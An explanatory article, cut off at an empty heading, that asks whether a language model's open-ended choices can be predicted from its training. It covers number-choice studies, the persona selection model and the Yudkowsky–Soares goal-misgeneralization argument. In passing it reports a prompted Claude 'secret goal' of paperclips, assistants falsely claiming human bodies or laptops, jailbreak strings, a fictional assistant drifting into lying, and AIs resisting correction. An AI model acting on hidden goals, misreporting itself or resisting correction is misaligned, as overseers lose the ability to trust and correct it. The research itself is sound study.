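# Can a language model's open-ended choices be predicted from its training data?

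## What the question asks

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Developers train it first on an enormous body of human writing and then train it further to act as an assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which is the form most people use. Many requests to an assistant have one right answer or a few good ones, but others leave nearly everything open, such as a request to name a favourite animal, write about anything, or spend an hour as it pleases. Researchers disagree about whether someone who knows a model's training can predict what it will choose in these open-ended cases, and about what happens when the training did not cover the available options.

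Asking for a number between 1 and 30 is one of the simplest open-ended requests. All thirty answers are valid and nothing in the request favours any of them, so a model that favoured none of them would give each a probability of about 0.033. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) measured the probabilities for three related models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Two of them gave 17 a probability of roughly 0.8. The third gave 0.53 to 15 and 0.47 to 17. Huang and Liu call this uneven spread a preference, a term that here doesn't imply the model likes anything.

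### From scores to an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single digits from a fixed vocabulary. At every step it computes a score $z_i$ for each token $i$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The operator sets the temperature, $T$. Lowering it shifts probability towards the top-scoring token, and in the limit of zero temperature the program always takes that token, which is called greedy decoding. Many operators also exclude the least likely tokens before the draw.

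The Qwen models write 17 in two steps, a 1 and then a 7, so the probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$P(17) = P(1)\times P(7 \mid 1)\times P(\text{stop} \mid 17)$$

The last factor is needed because the answers 1 and 17 begin with the same digit. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed such products for every integer in the range, across 18 lines of open models. Earlier studies had sampled answers and counted them. The exact figures show that the unevenness comes from the model rather than from sampling. At temperature 1, cutting off the unlikely tokens added a median of only 0.035 to the distance from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to just under 1.

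Training sets the scores. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how a document continues from its beginning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls a model with only this training a base model. A base model tends to continue a text rather than answer a request, so an experimenter who wants a number from it has to write a text in which a number comes next. Ansari used two worked examples followed by the real question. Post-training covers the later phases, in which developers use example replies, ratings and rewards to make the model respond to a user's message as an assistant would. It changes the number choice a great deal. In all fifteen pairs of base and post-trained models that Ansari could compare, the spread of numbers was less even after post-training.

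### Which training distribution?

People often say that a situation lies inside or outside "the training distribution", and they can mean three different bodies of material.

A language model's training data includes pre-training text and post-training examples. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open pre-training corpus of three trillion tokens, made up of web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedic articles. Text like this includes people's lottery picks and guessing games. The post-training examples are dialogues with model replies, and pairs of replies with the better one marked. Reinforcement learning is different because it supplies no text to imitate. The model generates its own attempts at a task, and a reward makes the successful ones more likely next time. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly released family of models, covers pre-training,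 supervised fine-tuning on examples, preference tuning and reinforcement learning in separate chapters.

A request can closely resemble one kind of training data but not another. The number request surely resembles passages in the pre-training text, but it may or may not resemble a post-training example. A reward that only checks whether the answer is valid would score all thirty integers equally, so reinforcement learning with that reward would not directly favor 17. A forecaster therefore learns little from hearing that something "was in the training data" without knowing which data is meant.

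Outsiders can inspect none of the three for most commercial models. Ansari writes that post-training data are not public for any model in the study, but they are public for at least one. The OLMo Team (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, released both the instruction data and the corpus for its 7-billion-parameter model, which is among Ansari's fifteen pairs.

### Listed options, open options and unfamiliar ones

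In a forced choice, the experimenter lists the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses the simplest version, which counts a single output token as the whole choice. Small changes to the list matter. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares the strict format with an expanded one in which the model may also reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

An open-ended choice has no list of options and no goal that singles out an answer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested the same twenty models with and without a list of options. They offered each model pairs of tasks and had it start on the one it picked. They also gave each model free time, once for writing and once with a command line and web access. The number request falls between the two designs because its range fixes the options without listing them, which makes the choice easy to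 measure.

Findings from multiple-choice questions may not hold for open-ended ones, and vice versa. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites earlier studies with mixed results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that survey answers become closer to random after a correction for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found that models show stronger cultural leanings without a fixed list of answers, but Moore and colleagues found that answers are fairly consistent across the two formats.

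The training prior of an option is the probability that the trained model gives it before the present situation adds any reason for or against it. For 17 in the smaller Qwen models that is about 0.8. Some options lie outside the training prior, and they do so in different ways:

- The option combines familiar features in a new way. *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) pairs a deep value with a shallow preference, so that a tester can see which of the two a model follows when they come apart.
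- The option is nearly absent from the training data, like a programming language that appeared a month after the developers closed the corpus.
- The option became reachable only through new tools or abilities. A model with a command line can meet the number request by running a random-number generator, and the same model without one cannot.

"Outside" means that little in the training shaped a token's probability, so that probability is a poor guide to what the model will do. It is still above zero, since the formula above gives every token at least a small probability.

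### What a prediction can be right about

When a model is asked to pick a number from a range, a forecaster may predict the exact number (17), the kind of number (neither end of the range, not a round number), a ranking (17 more likely than 15, and 15 more likely than 23) or the whole probability distribution. Much of the disagreement over whether models are predictable arises because people have different levels of detail in mind.

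How demanding the exact option is depends on the model. When the program samples its answer, even someone who knew the distribution perfectly could predict the answer only as often as the most likely one comes up. By Ansari's figures, that is 4.5 percent of the time for the base version of OLMo 2 7B and practically always for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model.

A forecast can correctly identify a model's most common answer but misjudge how often the model gives it. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 for integers from 0 to 10. Both the base models and the post-trained models favoured 7. But the base models spread their answers almost evenly, while most of the post-trained models were roughly ten times as far from an even spread, or further. A forecast based on the base models would have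 correctly picked 7 but greatly underestimated how often most of the post-trained models chose it.

An estimate can also get the probabilities nearly right but the winner wrong. Huang and Liu altered one internal unit of a Qwen model and estimated how the thirty probabilities would change under one wording of the request, based on how they had changed under seventeen others. The estimate removed 88.9 percent of the error in the distribution but still had the wrong winner. Before the alteration, 17 had a probability of 0.60 and 15 had 0.40. Afterwards they had 0.49 and 0.51, but the estimate kept 17 narrowly ahead. Huang and Liu picked this wording because the answer flipped, and the estimate had the right winner for the other seventeen, so the case shows that such a miss is possible but not how common it is.

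Predicting what kind of option a model will choose is also different from predicting the exact option. The post-trained models in Ansari's study almost never return the ends of the range and mostly avoid multiples of ten, but the integer chosen most often differs from model to model.

### Where a prediction can come from

The most direct method is to count how often each option appears in similar settings in the training data and predict that the model will choose the frequent ones. Anyone with the data can check the count, but counting can miss an influence completely. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, trained a Qwen model on examples that they had screened to remove any visible link to Ronald Reagan. The share of replies that named Reagan as the favourite leader rose from 9.4 to 98.4 percent, and neither a keyword search nor a language model that read the examples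 predicted any of the increase. This is close to a worst case for counting, because the screening had removed the visible links that counting relies on.

Another method is to sample the base model and use its answers to forecast the assistant's. These answers already reflect frequencies across the entire corpus and, to some extent, context, but they don't reflect anything that post-training adds. Ansari's base models return the ends of the range only 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as an average number in between, a weaker form of the near-total avoidance seen after post-training. They don't avoid round numbers at all, so a forecast based on them would have missed the avoidance of round numbers that appears after post-training.

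The remaining method is to predict the choice from the sort of character the training material suggests. Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, and that a training example makes the assistant more like whoever would have written it. For the number request, the character might be a person who wants to seem spontaneous. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, whose work Ansari uses as the human comparison, thought that such a person rules out the ends of the range, the midpoint and even numbers. Post-trained models avoid the ends completely, hardly avoid the midpoint, and avoid even numbers consistently only when the range goes up to 100. Kubovy and Psotka's account does not cover round numbers. The method predicts the kind of answer fairly well, but not which models will say 17 and which 15.

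### Forecasts and explanations after the fact

After a model has picked the number 17, the choice seems easy to explain. 17 is odd, prime and away from the ends of the range, and people think of it as random-looking. Most of this explanation would also fit 23. Explaining a behaviour from the training data after seeing it is called retrodiction. A corpus of trillions of tokens holds a precedent for almost anything, so finding one is weak evidence that it caused the choice.

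Philosophers of science have argued since the nineteenth century over whether predicting a result supports a theory more than explaining it afterward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reviews the debate. Whewell gave special weight to theories that predict surprising results, and Popper distrusted theories that their defenders could stretch to fit any outcome. In an example from Patrick Maher, one person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another person predicts all hundred in advance and gets the first 99 right. Nearly everyone trusts the second person more about the last flip, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method.

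Keynes held that the date of a hypothesis adds nothing to its support, and that hypotheses proposed early merely tend to have independent support. Colin Howson gave the example of an urn of black and white tickets, where an estimate of the share of black tickets can be built entirely to fit a long run of draws and still have excellent support from those draws. Both replies seem right, but they do little to support the story about 17. In the urn example, a fixed procedure leaves only one number to estimate. Someone explaining a model's choice afterwards can pick the passage, the phase of training and the character with no rule to limit them, and this freedom weakens the explanation more than its date does.

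Even published predictions can keep some of this freedom. In the Reagan experiment, Wang and colleagues also proposed their own method, which adds an average of the training data's internal representations to an untrained model's computation. They reported the best result over a range of strengths, but a forecaster would not know in advance which strength to use. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They trained models towards one trait at a time and had Claude Opus 5.5 predict, without seeing the results, how the other traits in a set of 24 would shift. The forecasts correlated with the actual shifts at about 0.21 to 0.35, depending on the theory Claude had to apply. Forecasting from the same training's effects on other models gave a correlation of 0.71.

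That last figure matters because a forecast has to beat something, and chance is usually too easy. In *Looking Inward*, a 2024 study of whether models can predict their own behaviour, *Looking Inward* (2024) sets the bar at always guessing the most common response, and before special training only GPT-4o cleared it, slightly. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, who forecast the course of training runs, use a skill score that carries over well. In its simplest form:

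$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of the baseline}}$$

The baseline forecast repeats the last value seen. A perfect forecast scores 1, one that matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Ansari's fifteen pairs allow the same calculation for the number between 1 and 30. The base model's favourite is also the post-trained model's favourite in three pairs, a higher rate than the one in thirty expected by chance. Always guessing 17, which requires no knowledge of the model, is right in seven. Predicting from the base model therefore misses twelve times and the constant guess misses eight, which gives the base model prediction a skill of −0.5. The comparison somewhat favours the constant guess, because 17 is known as a common answer from earlier observations of language models, but a forecaster today has those observations too.

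## The argument that models fall back on characters from human text

A base model learns to continue documents that people wrote, and many of those documents are about people. Marks and colleagues show a story, completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David has secretly wanted the same job for months, so he writes her a lukewarm reference. To finish such a story plausibly, a model has to track what Linda knows and what David wants. Similarly, the next post in a forum thread depends on who is writing it. Pre-training therefore rewards a network for modelling authors and characters.

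A developer can use this ability to make an assistant without further training, by giving the base model a transcript between a user and an "Assistant" and having it write the Assistant's next line. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 with fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant was helpful. Post-training then changes the network so that the Assistant's lines become more knowledgeable and helpful. According to the persona selection model, the network is still writing lines for a character, and post-training has selected and refined that character from the many it could already write. If so, in a situation that post-training never covered, the network should do what this character would plausibly do.

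Parts of the argument predate Marks and colleagues' work. Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argued that a network predicting a text comes to represent the beliefs and goals of whoever wrote it. *Simulators* (2022), by the pseudonymous writer janus, distinguished the network from the characters in its output, roughly as one distinguishes the laws of physics from the things that obey them. *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, pointed out that the network need not settle on one character. In a game of twenty questions, a model that says it has thought of an object may name a different one each time the user regenerates the final answer. *the void* (2025), by the blogger nostalgebraist, argued that the Assistant began as a character with almost no content, because no such AI existed when the first scripts for it appeared, and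 that models have had to infer the rest. Marks and colleagues do not claim that the idea is original. They named it, stated it more exactly and surveyed the evidence.

### What the theory predicts

In the exact statement, pre-training gives the network a probability for each candidate character $c$, and every post-training example counts as evidence about which one the Assistant is. If the example pairs a request $x$ with a reply $y$, then in symbols:

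$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, c)\,P(c)$$

Suppose there are only two candidate characters, a patient tutor and a sarcastic expert, and each starts with a probability of 0.5. The tutor would give a certain polite reply with probability 0.9, and the expert would give it with probability 0.3. One example of that reply raises the tutor's probability to 0.75, and ten raise the odds in the tutor's favor to 59,049 to 1. An example of a reply that both characters are equally likely to give doesn't change the odds.

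A forecast for a new situation $s$ then averages over the characters that remain:

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_c P(a \mid s, c)\,P(c \mid s)$$

Here $a$ is a possible answer. The situation appears in the last factor because a conversation also carries evidence about who is speaking.

The averaging leaves two kinds of uncertainty. Several characters may fit the training equally well, and any one of them may have no settled view, as with the choice between 17 and 15.

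The theory is most useful for predicting traits that post-training did not target, because it implies that a model also picks up traits that tend to accompany the targeted ones in human text. If patient tutors in books tend to like owls, an Assistant trained only to be patient should lean towards owls too. *Story Imprinting* (2026), an experimental paper on training models with short stories, mentions a possible real example. When asked which university it would have attended, ChatGPT often answers MIT. The choice fits a technically expert character, though nobody outside OpenAI can rule out a more direct cause in its training.

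Marks and colleagues accept that post-training can also teach new abilities, such as the syntax for calling a tool. They allow that the Assistant may differ between conversations, and that the network can break character or portray the character poorly. They also consider the strictest reading of their first formula, that post-training only reweights characters, somewhat too strong for the evidence. These concessions are reasonable, but each gives a defender of the argument another way to explain a failed prediction.

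### Human habits and a secret goal

Marks and colleagues first point to assistants that talk as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our biology". This is weak evidence that models fall back on characters specifically, because popular articles on the subject use the same phrases, and a model that only reproduced common wording would write them too.

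Stock phrases are a weaker explanation for what a Claude model said while running a small vending business. It told a customer that it would deliver products in person and that it was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Developers had no obvious reason to reward either claim, but both would suit a person doing the same job. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. Training for success in the game would be unlikely to teach panic, but a human player in trouble might well panic. Marks and colleagues chose these anecdotes after the fact and don't say how often assistants behave this way.

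Marks and colleagues give an example that comes close to an open-ended choice. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and they wrote the first words of its private reasoning: "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips", planned not to mention paperclips, and then gave the user an ordinary answer. An AI that destroys the world to make paperclips is a stock character in writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues consider it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded this goal.

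Almost any goal would have completed the sentence, and someone who knew that literature could have named paperclips as a likely answer beforehand. The example is good evidence that a model falls back on familiar characters when its instructions don't specify an answer, but it isn't evidence that Claude has a secret goal, because the experimenters introduced the idea of one. They also report only one completion, so it is unclear how often paperclips come up.

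### Evidence from inside the networks

As a network processes text, each layer outputs a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can search these for patterns that correspond to concepts. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a pattern for inner conflict that appears both when the model faces an ethical dilemma and when it reads a story about someone who does. When they added the pattern for sycophancy, secrecy or sarcasm to the activations, the Assistant began to behave that way. So the network uses some of the same patterns for the Assistant as for people in stories.

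Much of this machinery dates from pre-training. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), a study of how models represent emotion, found that simple classifiers could detect emotion in the activations of base models as accurately as in those of post-trained ones. The paper presents this as direct support for the persona selection model. The result does support the claim that the machinery comes from pre-training, but any method that adjusts an existing network in small steps would tend to reuse what is there, whether or not the network organises it into characters. Marks and colleagues also caution that patterns left over from pre-training may be easier for researchers to recognise than newly learned ones, which would make reuse look more complete than it is.

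In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for characters in the activations of three post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 275 roles, ranging from consultant and gamer to ghost and hive, and prepared five instructions for each. They asked the same 240 questions under each instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role from each model. Another model rated how fully each answer was in character. The researchers discarded the answers that were not in character and averaged the activations over the rest to represent each role as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

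They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation among the roles. The leading direction was very similar in all three models, with ghosts, bards and tricksters towards one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants towards the other. The models' default voice lay 3 percent of the range from the consultants' end, while on the other leading directions it lay 27 to 50 percent from the nearer end.

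Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation in the default voice minus the average activation in answers that were fully in role. Adding or subtracting multiples of this difference changes how the model presents itself. When told to be an economist, Qwen normally says that it comes from an Alibaba laboratory. After the researchers subtracted a multiple of the difference, it said that it was born in São Paulo.

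The most important test of the persona selection model used base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. They had these models complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each strength. As they pushed harder towards the Assistant end, the completions described more therapists and consultants, fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose, and more traits like friendly, kind and helpful. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant derives mainly from helpful human characters and that the idea of being an AI is added later.

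This is the best evidence so far that the Assistant grew out of a kind of person already present in the base model, but it doesn't show that the base model contained the finished character. The researchers derived the axis from post-trained models, and when they repeated the role analysis on base Gemma, they fed it answers that the post-trained version had written. The role directions also account for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Much of the rest probably reflects the text's topic and sentence structure. The axis suggests that the default character is something like a consultant, which helps a good deal in predicting the model's tone but very little in predicting its favourite number.

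### Mistakes no character would make

Assistants sometimes behave unlike any character. Models that can do advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it confirmed the sum in its reasoning, called it incorrect at the start of its answer, then apologised and called it correct. Zou and colleagues (2023) used an automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, an effect such strings wouldn't have on an ordinary person.

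Marks and colleagues reply that an author's limitations can distort a character. Suppose someone in a novel says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may want the character to be mistaken, or may not know the right temperature. The line counts against reading the book as a portrayal only if it serves some purpose other than portraying the character, such as hiding a code in the digits. They attribute the letter-counting errors to the network's ignorance, and compare using the adversarial strings to getting the author drunk. They suggest that the contradictory answer about the sum results from two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, as someone who knows arithmetic and as someone who says no to what looks like a trick question.

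This reply risks making the theory untestable, because no behaviour can count against it if every unhuman act is a bad portrayal of a human-like character. The explanation from ignorance can at least be tested. If it is right, a network that cannot count the letters in "strawberry" should also fail when it writes the lines of a spelling champion, and the mistake should become rarer as networks improve. The contradictory sum is a harder case because the network could plainly do the sum, and Marks and colleagues fitted the two conflicting ideas to the behaviour after seeing it. Their account would become a forecast if someone used it to predict which questions will produce the flip.

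One reader raised the same worry in the discussion of the post. The theory's best-known success is its explanation of why training on insecure code makes a model broadly malicious. The reader argued that the theory could have explained a benign model just as well, since most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm. One author replied that the training examples look too blatant for carelessness and that the right comparison is with the same model before the training. The author also pointed to models that learn archaic names for birds and then answer as if they lived in the nineteenth century. The reader conceded that the theory could less easily have explained the opposite result in that case. The defence works fairly well for the bird names, but for the code it depends on how blatant the examples look. The two judged this differently after the result was known, and a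 forecast written down beforehand would have avoided the argument.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) draws a more testable conclusion, that if post-training selects and refines a character the base model already has, the base model should contain all of that character's ingredients. Researchers can then ask how much of the assistant's behaviour they could learn by questioning the base model alone. Ansari's results on number choices provide limited and mixed evidence, since the base models shared some of the assistants' habits but seldom their favourite number.

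### Bees, crows and spreadsheets

*Story Imprinting* tested whether the Assistant takes on the habits of characters who resemble it. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on 8,000 short stories about people. Half of the stories have a helper who is polite and helpful, and the other half have a contrasting type, such as a dismissive helper. In half of the stories of each type, someone tells the helper not to do something and the helper abruptly changes the subject, to bees if the helper is helpful and to crows if dismissive. A second version of the data swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn.

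In ordinary chats afterwards, when a user told the Assistant not to do something, it showed the helpful characters' quirk about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about 10 percent. When it was instructed to be dismissive, the dismissive characters' quirk became the more common one. The resemblance also extended to a trait nobody would notice in a chat. With GPT-4.1 and stories that differed only in the name of the helper's university, the Assistant adopted the quirk of helpers from places like Stanford and MIT 49.6 percent of the time, and the quirk of helpers from less prestigious universities 21.7 percent of the time.

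Another experiment used stories to change which task Kimi chose. The helper in these stories always gave good advice about spreadsheets, and only body language hinted at pleasure or reluctance. Kimi chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task with probability 66 percent after stories with a helper who seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, 43 percent after neutral stories, and 16 percent after stories with a reluctant helper. The enthusiastic stories also made it choose logic puzzles more often, although they never mentioned logic puzzles. Copying phrases cannot explain these results, since no character stated a preference or turned a task down. The model must have picked up something like an attitude and acted on it in a new format, as the character account predicts.

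The bee stories fit the theory less well. Under the theory, a post-training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, but these stories never mention the Assistant, and human text surely contains no established type of polite person who talks about bees when told not to do something. *Story Imprinting* instead proposes that the network ties the quirk to the internal state it is in when such a character is about to speak, and that a sufficiently similar state in a chat sets off the same quirk. In preliminary trials, stories about AIs did not transfer significantly better than stories about people, although Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant to draw on the AIs in its training text.

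If this explanation is right, resemblance helps predict whose habits the Assistant will pick up, but the habits can be arbitrary. Someone who knew only that the Assistant resembles a polite professional could not have predicted bees. In real training, other text dilutes such stories, and when the researchers trained a base model on their stories mixed with text resembling pre-training data, the transfer was substantially weaker.

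### Whether anything besides the character has goals

Even a perfect description of the Assistant might leave out part of what drives the system. Marks and colleagues say they are confident that the character is an important part of current assistants' behaviour, but less confident that it is the whole explanation or that it will remain a good one. At one end of the range of views they describe, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as that serves them. A popular cartoon depicts this as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster, holding up a friendly mask. If this view is right, a forecast based on the character could fail without warning in the unfamiliar situations where it is most needed. At the other end, the network resembles an operating system that runs a simulation, and all the goals belong to the character inside it, so knowing the character would be enough for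 a forecast.

Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which a model learns a simple mechanism in post-training for switching between characters. For example, a network trained to keep users engaged might learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and switch to a livelier character. The whole system would act as if it had the goal of holding the user's attention, though none of its characters has that goal, so someone who studied each character separately would miss it. Such a mechanism would probably be crude, and its effective goal would be easy to guess from what the training rewarded, so a forecaster would do better to look at the rewards than at the characters.

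Marks and colleagues have two reasons for expecting the character to account for most goal-directed behaviour. The first is that post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already has. The second is that a network that can write many goal-directed characters already has flexible machinery for pursuing goals, and adapting it should be easier than building something new. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seem to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed play without any human characters, because networks that began with random settings and no human games have mastered Go. The more of a model's training consists of reinforcement learning, the less safely a forecaster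 can assume that a character explains the result. Marks and colleagues say their account did not seem to weaken during 2025, when post-training expanded a great deal, but this is only their impression.

One of their experiments shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect what the model writes as the user. They wrote a user message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks depending on a coin flip. Heads meant working out a dice probability, one of its most preferred tasks, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of its least preferred. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The preference persisted across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, while the base model stayed near even odds.

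A pure predictor of what users write wouldn't be expected to favour heads, so the result is evidence against the strictest form of the operating-system view. It doesn't distinguish between the other explanations. The network itself may have acquired the preference, it may have learned to write stories in which things go the Assistant's way, or the Assistant's traits may affect every voice it writes. Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour without the usual chat formatting is also evidence against a hidden agent. When it receives a request for a poem about cats in this form, it continues the text as if it were part of a data file, much as a base model might, and shows no sign of pursuing a goal.

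Training could also keep a single character and gradually change it. The forecast scenario *AI 2027* (2025) describes an assistant that starts out helpful and honest, but its idea of honesty shifts a little each time a lie helps it finish a task. The resulting character would still derive from a human one, but it might resemble nobody in the training text. Forecasts based on human characters would then slowly become less accurate, with no clear point at which to stop trusting them.

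*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critical reply to the post, accepts the theory as roughly true of today's models but argues that it will fail for much more capable ones. In its example, a robot running Claude wants to make coffee and a baby is in the way. A friendly character would not think of kicking the baby aside, or would reject the idea once it saw the outcome, and human text has plenty of guidance on such cases. But a far more capable system would have concepts and options that no human has written about. The essay uses invented verbs to illustrate this, asking what a virtuous Claude would think of "plorking" something as opposed to "warthing" it. Human text would not answer that question, so the choice would depend on how the network extrapolates, and training with rewards for programming and mathematics would shape that extrapolation differently from the way people develop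 their values.

A commenter objected that the model would never suddenly have to guess how a superintelligence behaves, because the motives strengthened throughout training should mostly persist. This is a good answer to the fear that the model's character would change abruptly. But predicting its choices is still difficult, because even if the model stays kind, a forecaster may be unable to tell which of two unfamiliar options its kindness would favour.

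## The argument that wide choice makes preferences unforeseeable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that even someone who knew everything about an AI's training could not predict what it would choose once it could have almost anything. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), this claim is one step in an argument that an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone, but it can be judged separately from that conclusion. It appears in the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For". One of the questions listed for that chapter in the book's online supplement (*Resources for Chapter 4*) is why an AI trained to be helpful would turn out to want something else.

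### Ice cream and its four premises

Suppose that aliens who understand evolution very well study our distant ancestors. They know that human taste buds evolved to favour digestible, high-energy food, which mostly means fat and sugar, and they may also know that humans need salt. They try to predict what humans will eat once people can make nearly any food. A sensible method is to look for whatever has the most fat, sugar and salt. This leads the aliens to predict raw bear fat covered with honey and sprinkled with salt flakes, but humans filled their shops with ice cream instead.

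The chapter makes its case through stories like this one, but the argument comes down to four premises:

1. Training shapes what a system chooses among the options it meets during training.
2. Many different preference orderings would lead to the same choices among those options.
3. These orderings disagree about options that training never included.
4. A more capable system gains such options and takes the one it ranks highest.

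If all four hold, someone who knows how the system was trained can tell only that it has one of many possible preference orderings, which rank different options first. Evolution could not have made people dislike sucralose (a calorie-free sweetener) or contraception, because their ancestors never encountered either. People now choose both, knowing that neither serves the function for which the taste for sweetness and the desire for sex evolved.

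*IABIED Book Review*, a review of the book's main arguments and the replies to them, quotes the version about AI. A company trains a chatbot called Mink to delight its users so that they keep paying. Mink comes to value something that delighted users provide in moderate amounts, much as berries provide moderate sweetness. Once Mink is powerful, the conversation it would most like to arrange might contain no delighted users, only strings of tokens that mean nothing to a human reader. Training didn't rule out such strings because users never typed them.

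### How many preferences fit the same training

The claim that several goals can fit the same training has experimental support, though the book doesn't use it. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment with a program that learned to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The researchers rewarded the program for reaching a coin, which they always put at the end of the level. When they later put the coin in random places, the program still ran to the end and rarely picked up the coin. In training, "go to the coin", "go to the end", "go to a yellow thing" and "go to a round thing" had all earned the same reward.

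So a forecaster could not have worked out from the reward alone which goal the program would learn. But anyone who looked at the training levels could have noticed that the coin never moved and named the end of the level as a likely alternative. Putting coins in random places during training also helps the program learn to go for the coin. The experiment shows that training can leave a few plausible candidates for the learned goal, whereas for Mink to end up with gibberish, training would have to leave a vast number of implausible ones.

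A small calculation shows how the number of candidates grows. If training fixes the order of $k$ options and the system later has $n$ to choose from, the number of complete orderings that agree with the training is

$$\frac{n!}{k!}$$

and the old favourite is still on top in a share $k/n$ of them. Suppose a creature's training makes it prefer meat to berries and berries to roots. Add three new foods and 120 orderings remain possible, with meat still first in 60. Add 97 new foods and meat stays first in only 3 percent of the orderings.

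These percentages are forecasts only if every ordering is equally likely, which is a very strong assumption. It gives an ordering that puts gravel first the same weight as one that puts bacon first, but anyone who knows why the creature prefers meat to roots will expect it to prefer bacon to gravel. *IABIED Book Review* describes a parallel in statistics. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of data points, and almost all of them predict new points terribly. If all these curves were equally likely, large neural networks should be useless on new data, but they usually do well because training favours simple patterns over complicated ones.

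This weakens the argument from numbers but doesn't refute the argument as a whole, because the simplest pattern that fits the training may still not be the one the developers wanted, as with the coin. The forecaster now has to work out which patterns are simple for a network, and experiments can address that question.

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI's preferences might be chaotic enough for two attempts at the same training to end differently. Some research suggests otherwise. Draxler and colleagues (2018) found that separately trained networks are usually linked by a continuous path of networks that perform about as well, and Moschella and colleagues (2022) found that separately trained networks arrange their data in similar ways. However, neither result is about preferences. The models' choices of a number between 1 and 30 are more relevant, and if preferences behave the same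 way, a forecaster can expect to predict what kind of thing an AI will prefer, but often not which one.

Hardly anyone disputes that training shapes a model's choices among the options it includes, but critics say its influence extends well beyond those options. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that millions of people use AIs in situations that never appeared in the training data, often with new tools, and that the AIs rarely do anything like what the book's theory predicts. This is decent evidence that habits carry over to moderately new situations. It is weaker evidence about preferences over new options, because in most everyday situations even a model with strange preferences would have no option it ranked above giving a helpful answer.

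The last premise assumes that a system takes its favourite option, which the next section examines, and that the new options arrive before anyone can react. Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, sees no foreseeable way of building AI that would require a sudden jump from low to high intelligence. Developers would keep training a system as it gradually became more capable, so its training would come to include many of the new options. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that at some point an AI becomes able to resist correction, and that whatever it prefers at that point is final. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp point. They compare AIs to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which also couldn't take over the world. A gradual increase in capability would make forecasting much easier, since forecasters would only have to predict choices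 slightly beyond the options already tested.

### Tasting the aliens' guess

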